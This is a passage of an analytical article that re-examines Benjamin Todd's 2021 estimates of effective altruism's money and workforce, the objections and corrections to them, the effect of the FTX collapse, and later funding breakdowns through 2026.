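Todd's headcount was also wrong. He wrote that about 2,300 people were at level 5 on the engagement scale, but in October 2021 he added a note saying that this figure covered levels 4 and 5 together. Moss had estimated only 1,140 at level 5, close to Todd's own estimate in *New data suggests the 'leaders'' priorities represent the core of the community* (2020). Todd left the table unchanged, so its column is still labelled as people at level 5.

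One way to correct the table is to relabel the 2,357 people as levels 4 and 5. The percentages for each cause would still come from level 5 alone, but Todd had quickly checked the level 4 answers and found them so similar that he saw no point in redoing the tables. The other way is to keep the label and use 1,140 people. Their work is then worth $114 million, and AI's combined share falls from 12.7% to 11.5%, while global health's rises from 30% to 36%. Halving the number of people has the same effect as halving the price of their work, so this error can't move AI's share outside the range either.

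Relabelling seems better, since people at level 4 are a resource too. But it means putting a price on a full year of work from people who might only have attended a conference.

### Part-time organisers, outside workers and mismatched categories

Another commenter thought the table overstated the work going into meta causes because, apart from staff at meta organisations, most people who said they worked on movement building were volunteers running local groups part-time. The commenter guessed that the 885 people amounted to about 450 full-time workers, which would lower meta's combined share from 18% to 12%. Todd thought this seemed reasonable.

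This objection raises the upper limit for AI, because it increases AI's share of the people. With 450 people in meta work, AI has 430 of 1,922 people, or 22.4%. That is still below 28%, even without adjusting for students and part-timers among the 430. At $400,000 a year, the smaller headcount also lowers meta's share to 17%, again below the leaders' 23%.

David Manheim raised a different problem, which was that many people outside effective altruism already do the global health work its donors want done, so an extra EA member adds little there. In AI or biosecurity, members often disagree with others in the field about what to work on, and are harder to replace. Todd agreed that this was part of the explanation. He thought money should go where there were already institutions, measurable results and people who cared, and that committed members should work where those were missing. On this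 view, the contrast between 44% and 6% is partly a sensible division of labour. But Todd considered this only a moderate reason to donate to global health over biosecurity, because a donor worried about biosecurity's small workforce could pay to expand it, or invest the money and give it later.

The same thing happens in animal welfare. One commenter who had worked with groups funded by Open Philanthropy guessed that at many of the larger ones, under 10% of employees took any interest in EA material about other subjects, and far fewer filled in the survey. Todd's table counts these people's pay but not their work, so it understates the labour going into both causes.

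"Other near-term" causes had 12% of the people in the survey but less than 1% of the money. When a reader asked what these people were doing, Todd replied that he had taken the category from the survey and wasn't sure what it contained, though it seemed to be mostly mental health and climate change. Another commenter said it probably included people such as psychologists, whose jobs had nothing to do with effective altruism. Among respondents employed by EA organisations, only about 5% of the answers were for mental health and 2% for climate change. Removing all 235 people in this category from the table and halving the number of meta workers would raise AI's upper limit to 25.5%. Both changes are needed to bring AI close to the leaders' target, and even then the limit assumes an unlimited price on labour.

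### Did AI need more?

The target came from surveys of leaders at the 2019 Leaders Forum and a similar event in 2020, the EA Coordination Forum. The two sets of results were similar, and Todd preferred the 2020 results because they were more recent and their categories were closer to his. He added that the 2020 event had a higher concentration of staff from longtermist organisations, which may have influenced the answers. The organisers had not officially released the results.

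Taken literally, the 28% implies that EA donors would have had to give AI safety about $138 million a year on top of the existing $40 million. This assumes that a year of work is valued at $100,000 and that everything else stayed the same.

But the leaders may not have been dividing the same resources that Todd counted. In 2019 the organisers asked respondents to think of some fraction of Open Philanthropy's funding, possible gifts from other large donors, and the work and influence of the 1,000 or so most engaged people. This description leaves out most of GiveWell's smaller donors. Todd noted that GiveWell brings in many people who won't fund other causes, so leaders could not have redirected that money. Excluding the $105 million from global health donors other than Open Philanthropy lowers global health's combined share from 30% to 17% and raises AI's from 13% to 15%. Much of the excess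 in global health is therefore money that was never available for other causes, but AI's share is still well below 28%.

The leaders were also describing an ideal for the following five years, while Todd's table shows spending in 2019. A reader noted that the best division of all resources can differ from the best division of one year's donations. Todd agreed, and said that GiveWell's side was spending a larger fraction of its capital each year than the longtermists. He had written in the post that global health was already in "deployment" mode while other causes were still building capacity. A leader who wanted 28% of all resources to go to AI eventually could have been content with much less in 2019. This is a stronger objection to the claim that AI was underfunded than any adjustment to the price of labour.

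As Todd's comparison of May 2020 had suggested, the movement's core broadly agreed with the leaders, but the wider membership was less convinced. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, global poverty was the highest-rated cause overall. A target based on all members' views would have made the gap for AI smaller.

A commenter who first read the post in 2024 thought that using leaders' opinions as the ideal "hasn't really aged well", because the movement's leaders had lost much of their claim to deference since FTX collapsed. The commenter also found it odd that Todd aimed for more than half of all resources to go to longtermism, when members' actual giving suggested that they valued other things.

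The point about deference is fair, though it applied before FTX too. A poll of a few dozen people, many of whom probably answered quickly, was never strong evidence about how much money AI safety could use well. The argument from actual giving is weaker, because Open Philanthropy and GiveWell's donors supplied most of the money, so its distribution mainly reflects what those donors wanted. Among the most engaged members, three times as many people worked in AI as in global poverty, which counts against the argument.

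Todd thought that "broad longtermism", rather than AI, had the largest gap in proportional terms. Broad longtermism means efforts to improve the long-run future in general ways, such as improving institutional decision-making or reducing the risk of war between great powers. The median leader wanted 10% of resources to go to it, and the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 14%. Open Philanthropy did not fund the area, Todd knew of no other EA donor giving it more than $1 million a year, and he estimated that fewer than 100 people were trying to work on it. He put its current share at 1%, which he considered generous, and listed its ideal share as 9% in his table. In the comments, he said the current share might be higher, but he still expected it to be under 3%. Even at 3%, the leaders wanted three times as much, compared with about twice as much for AI. Because the area had no established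 approach to expand, Todd wanted the extra money and people mainly to find out whether it deserved far more.

Todd hoped that other causes would grow until global health's share fell to the target, without necessarily reducing the amount spent on it. But he advised anyone who could work on either global health or a neglected cause, and was unsure which was better, to choose the neglected one. One reader took the figures as a reason to move some donations away from global health. Another objected that a donor should do this only if the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, and that a cause's small share of the total is weak evidence of that. Similarly, Todd had written in the post that comparing specific opportunities with the funding bar (the cost-effectiveness a project must reach to be worth funding) was probably more important than comparing shares. He thought people choosing a career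 should give the shares less weight than how well the work suited them.

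## How the figures were used, corrected and replaced, 2021 to 2026

Todd wrote the July 2021 post, which 80,000 Hours also put on the EA Forum, partly as career advice. He reasoned that if the movement had more money than it could spend well, it most needed people who could help spend it. That meant researchers with ideas for large projects, managers to run them and grantmakers to judge them. He estimated that one more well-suited person in such a role was typically worth as much as a new donor giving over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million. For research assistants, operations staff and other supporting roles, his range was $400,000 to $4 million.

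The jobs were scarce, though. Todd counted 40 jobs from the previous two months on the 80,000 Hours job board, or about 240 a year, for perhaps 1,000 early-career members looking for one. He told readers to aim for these jobs but keep a backup plan.

He called FTX "arguably a huge vindication" of earning to give, but thought its money made the next donor less valuable. He advised people early in their careers to look seriously at other options first. He said that even someone earning $1 million a year should spend a few months exploring direct work, unless they expected their income to grow a lot. He made exceptions for donors who could spot projects too small for Open Philanthropy, and for those giving to causes with less money to spare, such as global health.

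Todd also wanted people to found "megaprojects" that could usefully spend over $100 million a year, since most EA organisations could use tens of millions at most. One commenter, who had co-founded several companies, doubted that successful entrepreneurs would accept a few low-status years learning the field, and thought skipping those years would be dangerous in areas such as AI safety. An incubator for longtermist projects had already closed, apparently because it found too few potential founders.

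Another comment used the totals to estimate the return on past movement building. It assumed that formal efforts had used $250 million and 5,000 years of work over a decade, and that they deserved a third of the credit for everything the movement had. It put the return at $60 raised for every dollar spent and 29 years of future work for every year worked. The 29 years should be about 10, because the calculation left out the division by three. Without FTX, the $60 falls to about $40.

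One reader worried that people would remember the headline about abundant money, forget the warning about cryptocurrency, and make choices that relied on money that might not appear. Todd agreed that such side effects deserved thought, but he was more worried that people weren't being ambitious enough.

### Why not raise salaries?

A reader asked why the movement didn't address its labour shortage by spending far more on wages and recruitment. Todd replied that many organisations already paid well and that the most committed people cared little about money. He guessed that doubling salaries would increase labour by perhaps 10%. He said it would also damage the movement's reputation, because ordinary staff on $200,000 in London would earn more than the heads of most charities.

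He illustrated this with an organisation of 10 people, each paid $100,000 and each producing $1 million of value a year.

| | Staff | Pay | Value of work | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pay | 10 | $1.0 million | $10 million | $9.0 million |
| Double pay, 10% more staff | 11 | $2.2 million | $11 million | $8.8 million |
| 20% rise, 10% more staff | 11 | $1.3 million | $11 million | $9.7 million |

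The organisation could raise pay by about 80% to gain that one extra person before it was worse off. But this result depends on the $1 million figure. Doubling pay for 10% more staff is worthwhile whenever a person's work is worth more than 12 times the old salary, or $1.2 million in this example. Todd had just valued people in leading roles at over $3 million, so by his own figures doubling their pay would have been worthwhile, apart from the harm to the movement's reputation.

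Two commenters disputed the 10% as well. One pointed out that if engaged members didn't care whether they earned $50,000 or $200,000, most of the software engineers and consultants among them would be giving away over half their income, and far fewer did. The other asked why a movement that trusted basic economics on almost everything else abandoned it here, when its organisations had complained for years that they couldn't find staff. Both disclosed that they stood to gain from higher pay, and the second admitted to some discomfort at the thought of living well on a billionaire's donations. Todd conceded that some organisations probably underpaid, but at 80,000 Hours he thought salary was a key factor in under 20% of candidates' decisions. That figure covers only people who were already considering the job, so it doesn't show how many never applied.

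### Causes without a surplus

Other readers objected that bed nets, deworming and cash transfers could all absorb more money. Todd agreed that global poverty was shorter of funds than the movement's other causes, but said the shortage depended on how much good a donor expected per dollar. Funders would pay for more projects that beat GiveWell's top charities if anyone could find them. For projects about as good as the top charities, money and opportunities were roughly in balance. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, could absorb billions, but Todd thought it 10 to 20 times less cost-effective.

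Todd was less sure about animal welfare. Lewis Bollard, who runs Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme, had told 80,000 Hours in 2017 that people were scarcer than money. But many animal charities still said they would hire more staff with more funding, and their salaries seemed low. Todd admitted that he couldn't explain this.

### From an overhang to a bar

In early 2022, Bankman-Fried's new FTX Future Fund promised to give at least $100 million a year and possibly $1 billion, and *FTX Future Fund and longtermism* added it to Todd's breakdown as a major funder. In May the philosopher William MacAskill, who had introduced Bankman-Fried to earning to give, put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion in *EA and the current funding situation*.

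Around the middle of the year, Roman Ugarte updated Todd's donor table in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* and got $43 billion, because FTX's growth had nearly made up for Moskovitz's losses. He expected the movement to give away about $600 million a year, or 1.4% of the total. Like Todd, he concluded that donors were giving too slowly. But he had started from Todd's 2019 figure of $420 million, which included about $80 million from Open Philanthropy for global health. According to *Update on our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommended* (2022), Open Philanthropy gave $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2021. Replacing the $80 million with $300 million brings the yearly total to $640 million, before adding anything from FTX.

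Share prices were falling by then. Open Philanthropy (2022) reported that its available assets had dropped by about 40% since the end of 2021. It still raised its GiveWell allocation to $350 million, because GiveWell had found more good projects than expected.

That July, in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* (2022), Todd asked people to drop the term, which he had stopped using himself a few months after the 2021 post. Extra money always helps, though by less and less, whereas "overhang" suggests that any money beyond the correct amount is useless. He preferred to talk about the funding bar, which is the cost-effectiveness of the last project funded if the movement pays for all its possible projects, present and future, in order of the good they do per dollar until the money runs out. The bar falls when there is more money and rises when there are more good projects.

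By Todd's figures for global health, the marginal GiveWell charity did about 10 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers around 2015. The multiple fell to 7 in 2021 and rose to 8 in 2022, partly because markets had dropped and partly because of GiveWell's new discoveries. For longtermist work, he had no measurements but guessed at a larger change, from 10 units in 2015 down to 2 and then up to 3. He thought that a change by a factor of two would rarely affect a decision, while a factor of five or ten might, and only the longtermist fall was that large.

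Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, thought the old term "funding overhang" was still useful. In *What I mean by “funding overhang”*, he described a flow of people looking for funding and a flow of money available for projects. In an overhang, there is far more money than people to use it, so an extra capable person adds a good deal to the work done this year and an extra donor adds very little. Donors can save the unspent money for later, so it isn't wasted. He thought longtermist work had been in an overhang for about three years.

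Todd and Cotton-Barratt were mostly describing different things. Todd wanted to stop people thinking that extra money was worthless, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that it wasn't. But the bar combines the value of spending now with the value of saving for later, and Cotton-Barratt wanted a way to say that the value of spending now was close to zero. His definition is also nearer to the surplus that Todd had calculated in 2021.

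Vaidehi Agarwalla made a broader complaint in the comments: 80,000 Hours would introduce an idea in an engaging post for a wide audience, then later publish another post saying that people had taken it too far, often without admitting its own part in the problem. Her examples were earning to give, management consulting, talent gaps and now the funding overhang. Todd partly agreed, and added a link to his 2021 post. He said he had been open about his role in the other three cases, and that most of 80,000 Hours' main positions had never needed correcting in this way. He thought earning to give had done the most damage, but didn't think anyone had chosen the wrong career because of "funding overhang". He offered no evidence for that last claim, and in the 2021 post he had urged people who were earning to give to consider leaving.

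### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the staff of its Future Fund resigned. The fund had given away over $190 million since February, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022), and observers had expected it to supply up to 40% of that year's longtermist grants.

A commenter on the EA Forum estimated that the movement's wealth had fallen by about 70% since Todd's list, using Forbes's figure of $5.8 billion for Moskovitz. Moskovitz corrected this to Bloomberg's $11.3 billion plus $3 billion in foundations, and the estimated fall became 55%. The table applies both figures for Moskovitz to Todd's list and leaves the smaller donors unchanged.

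| $ billion | July 2021 | November 2022, using Forbes | November 2022, using Moskovitz's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 5.2 | 12.9 |
| FTX founders | 16.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Everyone else | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Total | 46.1 | 13.3 | 21.0 |
| Fall since July 2021 | – | 71% | 54% |

The $2 billion estimate for FTX was too high. Without it, the total is $19 billion, a fall of 59%. Excluding FTX from both years, the movement still lost over a third of its money. If there were still 7,400 active members, funds per person fell from $6.2 million to $2.6 million, well below the 2015 level of $4 million. Todd's formula for the overhang now gives $158 million a year, down from $775 million in his illustration and close to the 2015 figure.

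Inside Philanthropy fairly advised the movement's leaders to stop announcing that donors had "committed" $46 billion, since some commitments never materialise. Todd had warned about FTX, but the risks he named were a market crash or a stronger competitor, not fraud. But the article counted the same money twice when it reached $700 million a year by adding Good Ventures' giving to Open Philanthropy's. It also took Todd's breakdown by cause as a sign that longtermism had been gaining ground, which a table for a single period can't show.

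80,000 Hours later added notes to the top of the July 2021 post, one linking to a brief update from August 2022 and another to its advice after FTX collapsed, but left the table at $46.1 billion.

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX. It said in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it still expected to spend billions on longtermist causes over the coming decades, but would raise its bar for funding.

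In *My updates after FTX*, published in March 2023, Todd thought the movement's capital had fallen to about a third, a larger drop than the corrected table shows. He may have been counting from the peak, which *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* put close to $50 billion. Because new donations would replace some of the loss, he estimated that the funding bar had doubled since the summer. Open Philanthropy estimated that about 45% of recent longtermist grants would fall below its new bar. Eight months earlier, Todd had written that a factor of two would make little difference to most decisions, which may be true for someone choosing a career but clearly wasn't for organisations that depended on grants.

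Donations were now worth more, so ordinary earning to give looked better than it had in 2021. Todd became more sceptical of encouraging people to try to become billionaires, because this gives one person too much influence and may attract reckless people. He admitted that he had treated financial success as evidence of competence, and that wanting the movement to be "winning" had biased him. He thought it plausible that over half of the community-building efforts funded in 2022 no longer deserved funding.

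### More people and fewer donors in AI safety

In early 2024 Todd held more than 25 one-to-one meetings about work on catastrophic risks, mostly with senior managers and researchers. He reported in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) that many more people were working on AI safety, some of them new and some moving from other causes. Donors had less money, and Open Philanthropy supplied an even larger share of the funding. He concluded that starting foundations, raising funds and earning to give had become more valuable.

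In the comments he guessed that over 60% of the movement's resources for catastrophic risks went to AI or related problems. This can't be compared with his 2019 table, because the guess includes biosecurity work that concerns AI. He also used round figures of $20 billion for the money the community had to allocate and $10 billion for its "talent pool". In 2021 he had valued members' future work at about $20 billion.

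These figures came up in an argument about whether $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum at Open Philanthropy. One reader thought this could be true only if Open Philanthropy were spending its money very badly. Todd replied that if a second large funder improved the community's decisions by 10%, that alone would be worth $2 billion. Another reader doubted that a fund with a twentieth of the money could have so large an effect, and noted that it would fund many things Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway. Todd conceded that the spending would overlap, and said that having such an effect might take more than $1 billion.

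By the end of the year, Todd had more specific evidence from helping to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a smaller funder associated with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024), he wrote that over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience and the "rationality" community around the website LessWrong. Todd guessed that groups in the areas Good Ventures avoided had access to only about a quarter of the available money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others. SFF had planned to give $5–15 million in the round and gave over $19 million, but good projects still lacked money. After reading the post, Richard Ngo sold an extra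 $200,000 of OpenAI shares so that he could donate more.

In 2015 Todd knew funders who wanted to support AI safety but couldn't find researchers, whereas by 2024 he was listing organisations in need of funders. Good Ventures also had less room to increase its spending. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) reported that the foundation was nearing the rate needed to spend all its money in its founders' lifetimes, and that Open Philanthropy had begun to work with other donors on a larger scale. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, by an organisation that advises Good Ventures, called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". It was written to attract donors, which gave the organisation a reason to put the case strongly.

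### Newer counts

Todd's breakdown by cause relied partly on guesses. *Historical EA funding data*, first published in 2022, instead added up public grant records. Grants since 2012 totaled $2.6 billion, about 63% of it for global health. In the discussion of its 2025 update, one comparison showed that grants fell between 2022 and 2024 by 9% for global health, 13% for longtermist work, 23% for animal welfare and 21% for meta. A reader noted that the data lacked donations through the advisers Longview and Founders Pledge, and a single adjustment of $155 million would have changed many of the conclusions.

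In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), Lucas Moore of Giving What We Can compiled a more recent breakdown from figures that organisations had shared privately. About 50% of the money went to global health, 30% to catastrophic risks, 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. About 80% moved through GiveWell and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The yearly total for effective giving was approaching $2 billion.

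Moore did not list AI separately, so he gave no figure to compare with Todd's 10%. He also did not list meta work, scientific research or US policy. Three of his categories roughly match Todd's if we combine Todd's figures for AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks. The table shows each of the three as a share of their combined funding.

| | Todd, 2019 | Moore, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 56% | 56% |
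| Catastrophic risks, including AI | 28% | 33% |
| Animal welfare | 17% | 11% |

The division of money between causes had changed surprisingly little in six years. Most of the apparent fall in animal welfare's share comes from $23 million in the 2019 figure that Todd had inferred from donations to the EA funds. Without that money, its 2019 share was already 10%. The share for catastrophic risks also varies a lot from year to year, and was only about 20% of all the money in 2024.

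Some smaller funders concentrate almost entirely on AI. In *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analyst used organisations' websites to sort the 89 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for grants by cause area. AI received 86% of about $34 million, and biosecurity received 7%.

The number of donors in Moore's data rose by about 24% in 2025, from 69,000 to 86,000. Li, McCurdy and colleagues reported in *CEA is growing again* (2026) that the number of people engaging with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes had risen by 20–25%, after two years of moderate decline. Neither figure can be compared with Todd's headcount, which relied on members' ratings of their own engagement.

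Not everyone accepted that the movement had recovered. *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* was written with knowledge of the Centre's growth figures, but still says, "It seems to me that EA is dying". The rise in 2025 doesn't settle the matter, because two yearly falls of 10% and a gain of 23% would leave the programmes about where they had been in 2022.
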